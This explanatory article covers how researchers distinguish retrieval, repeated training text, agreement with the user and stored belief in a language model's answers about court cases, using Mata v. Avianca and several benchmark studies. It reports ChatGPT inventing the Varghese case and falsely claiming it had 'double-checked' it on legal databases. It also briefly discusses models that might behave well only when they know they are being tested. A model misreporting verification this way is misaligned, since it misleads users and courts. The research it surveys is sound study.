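# Telling what a language model believes about a real-world case from what it retrieves or repeats

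## Where an answer about a court case can come from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them factual questions, including whether a particular court case is real. A model that answers "yes" may be repeating the results of a web search, repeating text from its training, agreeing with the person who asked, or drawing on a settled picture of the world in which the case exists. The answer can look the same whatever its origin, so researchers have to vary the conditions or look inside the model to find out where it came from.

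The best-known example comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit in a federal court in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline after a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late, so Steven Schwartz, a lawyer on Mata's side, looked for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the filing deadline. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (P. Kevin Castel, 2023) describes how Schwartz tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine", because his firm's research database had limited access to federal cases. He first asked it to argue the point, and the reply cited no cases. When he typed requests such as "show me more cases", ChatGPT supplied them. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a 2019 date and a page number in the Federal Reporter, the series that prints federal appeals decisions.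 The clerk of the appeals court named in the citation confirmed that *Varghese* was not an authentic ruling, and the page number belongs to a different case.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. According to the transcript in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT answered yes and gave the full name and citation. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for the earlier confusion and answered that, "upon double-checking", the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial law databases. The programmer Simon Willison quoted this reply in full in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023).

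It is unclear when this conversation took place. In May 2023 Schwartz presented it as the assurance that had misled him. In June he said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel treated the shifting story as evidence of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. In both accounts, Schwartz asked ChatGPT a plain question about a case it had made up, and it answered yes. Many similar incidents have followed. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material.

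### What the model has to work with

At the hearing, Schwartz said he thought the site "was obtaining these cases from some source I did not have access to" (Fortune, 2023). That would be a reasonable guess about a search engine, but a language model without a search tool has no such source.

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers fixed during training. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next piece with the piece that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Afterwards, the weights hold many facts and some passages word for word, but the model has no stored copy of the training text to consult. Researchers call whatever a model can produce from its weights alone its parametric knowledge. *The Trilemma of Truth in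 Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) writes the basic operation as M(x) = P(τ | x), meaning that the model M assigns a probability to every possible next piece τ given a text x. While computing these probabilities, the model produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and examine.

After pre-training, a model is a base model, which only continues text. Given the words "Is Varghese a real case", it might continue with a second question or a paragraph in the style of a law blog. Developers then train it further on instructions and conversations, and reward the replies they prefer. This produces an assistant, which treats the same words as a question and answers it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) treats the base model and the assistant as separate sets of weights, so that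 one can ask what each stage of training contributed. The second stage teaches a style of answering, and a confident, obliging "yes" may come more from that style than from anything the model has stored about the case.

Training text also stops at a date called the training cutoff, and a court decision from after that date leaves little or no trace in the weights. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) sort their test facts by whether the models could have learned about them in training. A wrong mass for the Higgs boson, whose discovery was announced in 2012, contradicts something the model has probably learned. An imaginary physics discovery dated March 2026 does not, because their models have no information about that month. The cutoff does not explain ChatGPT's mistake about *Varghese*, since a real appeals decision from 2019 would have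 had time to get into the training text of a chatbot in use in 2023.

A model also works from its context, meaning all the text it receives for one answer: the developer's instructions, the question, any documents, and the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. Unlike the weights, the context changes from one user to the next. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) therefore separate the model (the weights) from the instance (the weights plus a particular context). They had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. Roughly half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the instance had just written.

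A search tool fetches documents and adds them to the model's context, the text from which it predicts its answer. This process is called retrieval. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts without those documents. An answer produced with a search tool can still cite a case that doesn't exist. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent before the High Court in England. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. It is unclear from the report whether a web page contained the case or the model made it up while summarising pages that did not.

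### Four explanations of a "yes"

Retrieval is the easiest explanation to rule out for the *Varghese* exchange. Willison pointed out that ChatGPT could not double-check anything, despite the claim in its reply. Schwartz's question contained only one surname, but the answer gave the full name of the case, the volume, the page and the year, probably because the model copied them from earlier messages that were still in its context. If so, its assurance that *Varghese* was real was based on text it had generated itself.

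Repetition of training text is harder to assess, because there was no genuine report of *Varghese* to repeat, but parts of the fake opinion were real. It names three actual federal judges, one of whom sits on a different appeals court. It also cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which Castel traced to a 1996 Supreme Court decision that has a different citation and does not discuss bankruptcy. ChatGPT seems to have recombined familiar legal parts. Willison bet, without access to the training data, that ChatGPT's assurance that it had double-checked was also a repeat. People who are asked whether they are sure very often reply that way, and he reasoned that the data must contain many such dialogues. He was right that a model can repeat a form of reply as well as a fact.

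An answer can also come from agreement with what has been assumed earlier in the conversation. Schwartz asked for cases as if there were cases to find, and as Castel put it, "the chatbot complied by making them up". By the time Schwartz asked about *Varghese*, it had already been discussed as a real case. If ChatGPT was agreeing with anything, it was with that assumption. A general tendency to say "yes" would be too simple an explanation, since *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in English, models lean towards "no" on yes/no questions, whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement.

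A model's answer to a single phrasing is weak evidence of anything stored in the model, because small changes of wording can greatly affect the answer. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) describes a test in which a user states a belief and then asks the model whether they hold it. The right answer is always yes, even when the belief is false. Across ten models, changing only the verb (such as "believe", "was told" or "seriously doubt") shifted accuracy from 50 points higher on factual claims to 14 points higher on false ones.

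The remaining explanation is belief in a functional sense, meaning a stored state that a model uses consistently in answering, reasoning and acting. Having such a state does not imply consciousness, and philosophers dispute whether to call it belief, but its consequences can be tested. Smolin and Wilder gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, drawn from screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case, they used some of the answers to infer the model's degree of belief, a single number z between 0 and 1, and then used z to predict the other answers. They required the log-odds of choosing an action to rise linearly with the log-odds of z, which prevents z from encoding arbitrary behaviour. The predictions ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of outcomes correctly for the most capable models,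 and did much worse for weak models. On this view, a model believes that *Varghese* is real if one such number accounts for the probability it states, its advice on whether to cite the case, and the bets it would take. However, the prompt contained the evidence for each case, so the results show consistency but leave open whether the state was already stored in the weights, as the definition requires.

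What little evidence there is about ChatGPT and *Varghese* points away from a belief. In May 2023 Willison asked it for a complete summary of the case. Sometimes he got a realistic fake, and sometimes an apology that it could find no information. A settled view should not come and go between runs of the same prompt. He was testing about three months after the original research, and the system may have changed in between. That leaves agreement and repetition as the likelier explanations, and one conversation cannot separate them. For that one has to change something and see whether the "yes" survives:

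| Source of the "yes" | Change the wording | Turn search off | Change the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text | Little effect while the document is in the context | The "yes" may vanish | The "yes" carries over wherever the document does |
| Repeated training text | The "yes" weakens as the question moves away from familiar phrasing | Little effect | The "yes" fails where the task needs consequences that the text never spelled out |
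| Agreement | The answer flips when the question leans the other way | Little effect | The answer follows what the user seems to want |
| Belief in the weights | Little effect | Little effect | The same view turns up in summaries, advice and decisions |

These tendencies have exceptions. If the training text states a claim in a hundred different phrasings, a model that is only repeating the claim will answer reworded questions about as consistently as one that believes it. A model with a firm belief may also still answer from a document that contradicts that belief.

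### Real, invented, or neither

A model may believe that a case is real, believe that it is invented, or have no belief about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define these three states by thresholds. Let K be what the model has learned. A statement counts as true for the model if its probability given K reaches a threshold ζ, as false if the probability of its negation given K reaches a threshold ξ, and as neither if both fall short. Their example is the statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo. The statement is false, but a model has no grounds for calling it false if the name Bissau never appeared in its training data.

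A model may believe that a court case is real, believe that it is invented, or have no belief about it. A well-trained model plausibly believes that *Zicherman* is real. ChatGPT in early 2023 most likely had no belief about *Varghese*, because there was no such decision for its training text to report. The training text of a model with a later cutoff probably includes many news reports and legal commentaries that describe *Varghese* as a famous fake. That model should believe that the case is invented, and be able to state who invented it and what the judge did about it.

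A bare "no" could come from either of the last two. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used multiple-choice questions to have 16 open models label statements about made-up places, medicines and words, and the models tended to overuse one label. One version of Alibaba's Qwen overused "false", so it denied statements it had no information about. The models were small by current standards, with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights each, and larger ones may do better.

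Some tests leave out the third option. Nutter and colleagues had models complete the sentence "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" (Tavoxidine is a made-up name) and compared the probabilities of the two endings. In an unmodified Qwen model, newly invented names scored nearly 3 points less real on average than well-known fictions such as the Millennium Falcon. In a larger Llama model, they scored 8.5 points more real. Either way, the score puts a name the model has never seen close to a well-known fictional one. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues avoid this problem by letting graders decide that a response shows belief in the true version of a fact, belief in the false one, or "genuine ambiguity".

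An easy precaution with court cases is to ask the model both whether the case is real and whether it is fake. A model that believes *Varghese* is invented should answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, whereas one with no belief about the case but a tendency to say "no" may well answer "no" to both.

### What depends on the difference

A lawyer mostly wants to know whether the case exists, and a court record is better evidence of that than any chatbot's answer. The source of the chatbot's answer matters to the lawyer because it determines when the chatbot will give the same answer again. If a "yes" came from a search result, the answer may change when the search fails or returns a different page, or when the model is used in a product without a search tool.

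Safety testing depends on the difference more directly. Sutradhar and Roger start from the worry that a model might behave well when it knows it is being tested and badly once it is in use. One remedy is to get the model to believe something false during the test, such as that no test is going on. Suppose the testers invent a lawsuit against the model's developer to see how the model responds. Its response is evidence of what it would do in a real case only if it believes the suit is real and isn't just playing along with its instructions. Sutradhar and Roger found that when they put a false fact in the prompt of an ordinary small model, the model often acted on the fact but almost always named the prompt as its source. They then trained models to use such facts as their own knowledge. They still did not claim that the models believed false facts about their own situation, because they could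 not tell from behaviour alone whether a model believed such a fact or was going along with it.

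## Asking the model with its tools switched off

The simplest way to check whether a model's "yes" came from a search is to switch the search off and ask again. Researchers call this closed-book questioning. The model receives only the question, whereas in an open-book test it also receives search results or other documents. A closed-book test of *Varghese* would disable every tool and ask whether the case is real in a new conversation, without Schwartz's earlier messages.

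When a model's tools are switched off, a "yes" cannot come from a retrieved document, but it can still come from the weights, from agreement with the question, or from a guess based on how the name sounds. The wording of the question can also give the answer away. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models which court had decided various cases. The models made almost no mistakes on Supreme Court cases, but each question included the case's citation, and only Supreme Court decisions appear in the U.S. Reports. The citation of a federal district court decision could point to any of 94 courts, and the models were wrong about those cases more than 80 per cent of the time.

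### Real cases and false premises

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 real cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts, spread across years and, for the lower courts, across regions. They put more than 800,000 questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of Meta's Llama 2, none of which had a search tool. For most questions they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero, so that each model gave its single most likely answer. They asked 14 kinds of question, from whether a case exists to what its central holding is, and checked the answers to nine kinds against legal databases. They had no answer key for the other five, so they asked each question twice at a higher temperature and counted contradictions. This method gives only a lower bound on the error rate, because two matching answers can both be wrong.

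Averaged over the direct, checkable questions, GPT-4 was wrong 58 per cent of the time and Llama 2 88 per cent. The question of existence looked much easier. These are some of the error rates, in per cent, when the prompt contained no example questions:

| Question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this real Supreme Court case exist? | 20 | 4 | 5 | 30 |
| Does this real appeals court case exist? | 24 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 16 |
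| Does this real district court case exist? | 17 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 24 |
| Who wrote the opinion in this district court case? | 92 | 91 | 99 | 99 |
| Question about a Supreme Court dissent that never happened | 69 | 34 | 99 | 0 |
| Question about an appeals court dissent that never happened | 84 | 41 | 98 | 2 |
| Question about when a case was overruled, when it never was | 53 | 82 | 100 | 3 |

GPT-3.5 said that 99.9 per cent of the district court cases were real, but it named the wrong judge for 91 per cent of them. It also affirmed district court cases more often than Supreme Court cases, although every model did best on the Supreme Court across the checkable questions as a whole. A model that recognised the cases should have affirmed the Supreme Court ones more often. Dahl and colleagues attribute the low error rates partly to a tendency to answer "yes" about any case. Their main test used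 only real cases, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored perfectly. They asked about fake cases in an appendix to demonstrate the problem.

GPT-4 denied the existence of roughly one real case in five, though it was the most accurate of the four models overall. It may have scored worse on existence partly because it said "yes" less automatically. Llama 2's answers depended heavily on the form of the prompt. When the researchers put three example questions and answers before the real question, it was wrong about all 15,000 cases, so those answers didn't come from knowledge of the individual cases.

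The last three rows of the table measure agreement with a false premise. The researchers asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, or asked for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision it had never overruled. They counted any answer that accepted the premise as an error. PaLM 2's answers accepted it almost every time. Llama 2's almost never did, but often because they denied that the real case or justice existed, so its good score reflects a tendency to deny. The question "What did *Varghese* decide about filing deadlines?" also assumes that there was a decision, so a summary in reply is much weaker evidence than a "yes" to a neutral question.

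Repeating a question helps less than one might hope. Dahl and colleagues sampled ten answers to a question and used the share that matched the model's main answer as a measure of its confidence. Confidence exceeded accuracy for all four models, by an average of about 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. Willison's changing summaries of *Varghese* were evidence against a settled view, but an answer that stays the same may still be wrong.

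### Newer models

Those error rates describe models from 2023 and should not be taken as current. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) says language models have improved "by leaps and bounds" since then but may still build on a user's mistaken legal premises. However, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that the rate at which GPT models invent legal authorities has not fallen consistently from one version to the next. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports the same for eight generations of ChatGPT models, with GPT-5.1 inventing citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

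One reason may be that newer models, as *Who Checks the Citations?* found, put more citations into each document and draw them from a wider and less standard set of cases. Older models did worst on obscure cases. In the Supreme Court questions of Dahl and colleagues, errors fell sharply only among roughly the most prominent tenth of decisions, ranked by their place in the citation network. A model could therefore recall more cases correctly than its predecessor and still invent as many. The type of authority also matters. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator judged 66.9 per cent of the precedents that the models mentioned to be false or misquoted, compared with 14.8 per cent of the laws.

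All such figures depend on the list of real cases that researchers check against, since a real decision missing from the list counts as an invention. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) found that the completeness of the list affected the reported rates, and that the sample of questions was too small to rank the models reliably. A more basic problem is that these tests count false citations in a model's own writing, so they don't show how a newer model would answer a direct question about a named case. A model might invent a case when a sentence in a brief needs a citation, but correctly say that the case doesn't exist when someone asks about it.

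### Comparing "real" with "fictional"

A yes-or-no answer shows only which reply won, and hides whether it won narrowly. The test that Nutter and colleagues applied to made-up names such as Tavoxidine uses the probabilities behind the reply. In the version that Sutradhar and Roger describe, the researcher writes "Is e real or fictional? It is", with the name under test in place of e, and reads off the probability of each possible next word. The score is

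p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

where P(real) is the probability that the next word is "real" and P(fictional) the probability that it is "fictional". A score of 1 means that all the probability shared by the two words falls on "real", and 0.5 means no preference. Sutradhar and Roger average the score over three wordings of the question and three versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They also switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning, so the score reflects its immediate continuation.

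Suppose a researcher tests three court cases and gets these numbers, all of them made up for illustration:

| Case | P(real) | P(fictional) | p(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* (real) | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| *Lindqvist v. Gulf Meridian Airways* (invented, plausible name) | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| *Okafor v. Baltic Union Airlines* (invented, matched control) | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

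The control is a case that the researcher invented to resemble the others in subject, court and style of name. It scores 0.78, although no training text could support it. Most of the 0.80 for the invented *Lindqvist* must therefore come from a general lean towards "real" for anything that looks like an airline case, so that score alone doesn't show that the model takes *Lindqvist* to be real. Subtracting the control's score leaves 0.02 for *Lindqvist* and 0.12 for *Zicherman*.

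Subtraction removes the lean exactly only if the lean adds the same amount to every score. If the lean instead multiplies the odds, for example because "real" is more common than "fictional" after "It is", the researcher should divide each name's odds by the control's. The odds of "real" against "fictional" are 9 to 1 for *Zicherman*, 4 to 1 for *Lindqvist* and about 3.5 to 1 for the control, so the odds for *Zicherman* are about 2.5 times the control's and those for *Lindqvist* about 1.1 times. The choice between subtracting and dividing matters most near the top of the scale, where scores of 0.95 and 0.99 differ by only 0.04 but correspond to odds of 19 to 1 and 99 to 1.

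One control is also too few, since a single invented name may sound unusually real or unusually false. Sutradhar and Roger used two sets of 24 pairs, each pair made up of a real thing and a fictional thing of the same type, and subtracted the average fictional score from the average real score. One set matched invented names with real ones, such as the mineral orrenite with olivine and the Kessreth Treaty with the Treaty of Ghent. On this set an unmodified Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, averaged 0.946 for the real names and 0.008 for the invented ones. They report both averages as well as the difference, because the difference can shrink either when scores for real things fall or when scores for fictional things rise. Training on planted false facts can raise the fictional scores.

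The formula also discards the total probability of the two words. If their probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, the score is 0.75, just as it would be at 0.60 and 0.20. With the first pair, however, the model has put 96 per cent of its probability on other continuations, perhaps "unclear" or "not a case I know". A researcher who wants to detect when the model has no belief should therefore record the sum of the two probabilities along with the score.

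### Plausible names

The score of 0.008 for invented names probably overstates how well the test would work on court cases. Names such as the Zathrian Ocean and the Zarethian Accord of 1847 sound like they come from fantasy novels. An invented case name usually consists of an ordinary surname, a "v." and a company, which may be real. The invented case Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, for example, combines a real surname with a real airline.

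What a model can infer from not recognizing a name also depends on the size of the category. There are only a handful of oceans, so a model that has learned them all has good grounds for calling an unfamiliar one fictional. Federal courts have decided so many cases that no one should expect a model to have learned them all. An unfamiliar case name is therefore weak evidence that the case is invented, and the sensible response is to have no belief either way.

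A model can also favour a name because it resembles the names of real things. This is a confound, a factor that moves the score in the same direction as the thing researchers want to measure. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a related confusion with sentences about chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). The probability a model gives a sentence is an unreliable guide to its category, because word choice and other surface features also affect that probability. In models with at least two billion weights, directions in the activations sorted the sentences at least as well as the probabilities did, and sometimes much better. These models therefore contained information about the categories that sentence probability captured poorly.

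Lepori and colleagues also used a control that would suit court cases. Some of their pairs contain the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". A researcher could likewise swap the defendants in two real airline cases and check that neither new pairing is a real case. Every part of the invented case names would be as familiar as in the originals. If the model still scored the real pairings higher, the familiarity of the parts could not explain the difference.

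### Before and after the cutoff

The training cutoff offers another control, because later cases leave little trace in the weights. A researcher can compare four groups: real and invented cases, from before and after the cutoff. With made-up average scores, a model that knows some case law might produce this:

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Invented cases | 0.55 | 0.58 |

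Real cases score 0.30 higher than invented ones before the cutoff, but only 0.02 higher after it. The difference, 0.28, is the part of the gap that depends on the cases having been around during training. If the gap after the cutoff were also 0.30, the researcher should suspect that the real names are more plausible, that the assumed cutoff is too early, or that the model is searching after all.

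The model may be unable to distinguish a real decision issued last month from one someone made up this morning, because neither was in its training text and so neither affected its weights. It has only the name, the date and the court to go on, and a careful inventor can match all of those. When the test is for belief, the right result for both groups on the right of the table is "neither".

The gap after the cutoff can be above zero even when the model knows nothing about the events. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, had GPT-4o-mini rate claims about events after its October 2023 cutoff, such as the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. The model answered in the role of various American adults, rating believability from 1 to 7. True claims averaged 4.03, and false claims for which the model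 had reported no factual basis averaged 3.75. The researchers then gave it a briefing on the persuasion techniques common in misinformation, with a reminder that such techniques do not make a claim false. The average rose to 4.69 for the true claims and fell to 3.03 for the false ones. The briefing contained no facts about the events, so the model must have separated the claims better by other signs, such as their wording and general plausibility. Another model had written all the false claims, while people had compiled the true ones from news and official sources, which may have made them easier to tell apart. A model could similarly answer questions about recent court cases correctly more often than chance without any information about the cases.

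In the columns on the left, "before the cutoff" means only that the model could have learned about a case. Dahl and colleagues found that errors were most common for the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. An obscure district court ruling from before the cutoff may be missing from the weights, just as a later one would be. Invented cases that have become famous as fakes, such as *Varghese*, belong in a separate group.

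### Checking what a model has no record of

The comparison works only if the researcher knows where the cutoff is, and a single published date can mislead. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimated cutoffs from what models could answer. From news reports of 2021 to 2025, they selected 1,713 questions, about seven a week, that nobody could have reliably answered beforehand. They told each model to write "I don't know" if it did not know, and another model graded every answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one. An algorithm then looked for dates at which the average grade shifted. It divided the timeline into segments with different averages, adding a break only where the improvement in fit outweighed a penalty for the extra break.

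Some models had more than one break. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Google's larger Gemma 3 model had breaks in February 2023 and May 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may come from different phases of training, with the later phases including only a selection of newer text. A ruling from mid-2024 therefore falls before Claude Sonnet 4's declared cutoff of January 2025, but in a period where the model scored lower than on earlier events. It would be safer to leave such rulings out of the four groups or put them in a separate group.

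Both the cutoff date a developer declares and the one its model reports can be wrong. OpenAI gave a cutoff of July 2024 for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, but the test put the break at September 2023, and the model gave September 2021. xAI declared November 2024 for Grok-4, and the test supported that date, but the model gave November 2023.

Even a correct date does not show that a model has information about a particular event. Guo and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o-mini in what year each of 20 news events happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event and which specific facts it could recall. They kept the eight events for which the model reported no reliable knowledge, gave no specific facts and rated its confidence at 1 out of 5. They then asked it to judge 800 invented claims about those events and name the basis for each judgement. It reported no reliable basis for 398 claims,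 general knowledge of the topic for 370, a resemblance to a known type of conspiracy theory for 31, and recall of specific facts for one.

The second stage mattered because a model can judge a claim about an event absent from its training data. For example, general knowledge is enough to reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implanted microchips in people at its 2024 meeting. A model can also lack a basis for judging a claim about an event that its training data covers. When the researchers repeated the check with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose cutoff came after the 2024 events, its responses still indicated no basis for judging 105 of the 240 false claims used in the main experiment. Those claims had never circulated, so training data about the events did not help the model judge them.

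A long court case may also begin before the cutoff and end after it. One of the 12 events that Guo and colleagues excluded was the trials of Donald Trump, about which the model reported knowledge from before its cutoff. A check for a court case should therefore ask about the underlying dispute and the ruling separately. Both stages of the two-stage check rely on the model's own reports, which can be wrong, as when Grok-4 and GPT-OSS-120B misstated their own cutoffs by a year or more. Dated questions with known answers, preferably about rulings from the same court, would avoid this reliance.

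### Refusals, hidden searches and assistant training

A model may refuse to answer a question even when its weights contain the answer, because developers train many assistants to decline questions about recent events. In *LLMLagBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29 per cent of the questions even for its best-covered period, and 95 per cent after its last break. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 per cent after its break, so it was more likely to make something up. Pęzik and colleagues count refusals separately from wrong answers because a refusal may hide knowledge. Dahl and colleagues counted a refusal as correct because a model that declines to answer has not stated anything false. That is reasonable for measuring invented law, but it doesn't separate caution from knowledge. They report that refusals were rare in their data.

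Refusals can also appear as malformed output. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) had a model check 10,471 short claims about Supreme Court rulings. With a summary of the relevant case, it always gave a verdict in the requested form. Without one, it failed to do so for 38 per cent of the claims, which the researchers suggest was reluctance to decide from internal knowledge alone. If they had excluded those claims, the closed-book results would have covered only the claims on which the model gave a usable verdict. The "real or fictional" test avoids this problem by writing the start of the answer for the model, but this also prevents the model from declining to answer.

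Researchers also need to make sure that the model has no access to outside text. A chat product may run a search without making it obvious, or add notes from earlier conversations. The surest precaution is to run a model with public weights on a computer that has no internet connection. With a commercial model, researchers can use the developer's programming interface with no tools enabled, and include some questions about events later than the model's release. Detailed correct answers to those questions would suggest that the model had outside text, or that the developer had updated it without an announcement. The prompt can also give the model information. In the no-search test of GPT-4o by Putta and colleagues, the prompt included a list of 3,299 real Supreme Court cases and told the model to cite only from it. The list suited their purpose of matching claims to rulings, but it meant that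 a real case name in the answer was no evidence that the model already knew the case existed.

Researchers can examine the effect of assistant training by running the "real or fictional" test on both a base model and the assistant made from it, since the test only requires a model to continue a sentence. If the base model scores real cases well above matched controls and the assistant does not, the later training has probably obscured something that the weights contain. If neither separates them but the assistant still answers "yes" to everything, the "yes" is a habit of answering. This comparison is not always practical, because a base model may continue "It is" with neither "real" nor "fictional", and developers of commercial models often keep their base models private. A difference between real cases and controls also doesn't show that the model knows what any court decided, since a model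 can learn to recognise a name before it can recall anything about it.

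## How search results change the answer

Most chatbots people use can now search the web, so their answers seldom come from the weights alone. When someone asks one whether *Varghese* is real, the system first decides whether to search, and if it does, the model writes a reply using both the retrieved text and its weights. The user usually sees only the reply, so a correct one doesn't show that the model would get the case right without searching. The model may also repeat an error from a bad page when it would have been right on its own.

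### The decision to search

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied the invasion and the capture. Perplexity, an answering service built around web search, also denied them and suggested that any reports of them came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

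Wired called these answers "expected behavior" because the events came after the models' training cutoffs (September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT). The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, the research centre at Columbia University behind the CJR article, disagreed. When it gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decided whether to search.

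Searching uses computing power and delays the reply, so chat products don't search for every question. An automated router decides whether to search based on the prompt and its context, and it can wrongly treat a question about today's news as one that the training data can answer. Companies do not disclose how their routers work. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged one question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

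ChatGPT's unaided answer was wrong because of its training cutoff, and the user received that answer because ChatGPT didn't search the web. The Tow Center is therefore right that the cutoff alone can't explain the change. But its comparison wasn't controlled. Many more reports were online on 5 January than in the first hours after Maduro's capture, and OpenAI may have adjusted the router in between. Answers also differed between products. When a reporter for Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's Grok the same questions about the capture, most answered accurately.

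Wired had, in effect, accidentally run a closed-book test. The model denied an event it had no information about, instead of answering that it could not tell whether the event had happened. The correct answer on 5 January hid this tendency but did not remove it, because a search does not change the model's weights. A chatbot could likewise deny last week's appeals court ruling when it doesn't search and summarise it accurately when it does. A researcher comparing such answers needs a log of whether each one involved a search, because the reply may not show it.

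### What the search returns

If the system searches, its answer depends heavily on which pages it finds. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six search-enabled chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from BBC articles published the same day, in six languages. The best four chatbots answered more than 90 per cent correctly. Over 70 per cent of all errors came from fetching the wrong source or finding nothing relevant. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer.

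The chatbots were 79 per cent accurate on questions in Hindi, compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages. They wrote fluent Hindi but cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details. A wrong answer of this kind is stronger evidence about the search index than about the model's beliefs.

A model that searches can still accept a false premise in the question. Suzgun and colleagues altered a fact in some questions, as a user might by misremembering the news. Models that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on sound questions scored between 19 and 70 per cent on the altered ones, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time. A chatbot can also find the right answer without noticing that the question was wrong. The model that spotted the most false premises (80 per cent) gave fewer right answers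 than one that spotted only 59 per cent but retrieved better sources.

Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published articles about that content and those claims. The web has plenty of accurate reporting on the fake *Varghese* case, but those reports help only if the system searches, finds one and includes the part that says the case was invented.

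### When a document contradicts the weights

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a retrieved page contradicts what the model would answer from its weights. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions about stable facts, such as who directed a film. Each model answered first without any document, then again with a confident false sentence placed before the question, such as one naming a different director.

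When only the false sentence preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent. When the model's own earlier answer stayed in the conversation before the false sentence, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 per cent. This prompt also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may account for some of the drop.

In this second version, the models were less likely to follow the false sentence when the subject was well known. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a subject appeared in a model's training data. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 84.6 per cent of the least-viewed subjects and 53.8 per cent of the most-viewed ones. In all five models, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views cut the odds of following the false sentence by 31 to 40 per cent. If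 the same pattern holds for court cases, models should be less likely to follow a false web page about a landmark Supreme Court decision than one about an obscure district court ruling.

The most informative comparison kept the false sentence in the context and changed only the instruction. When told to answer only from the document, the models followed the false sentence nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The model at 6 per cent had evidently been reporting the sentence without adopting it, because it returned to its original answer when the instruction changed. The model at 71 per cent may have accepted the sentence, or it may have failed to set it aside, so telling a model to ignore a document is a poor substitute for removing it.

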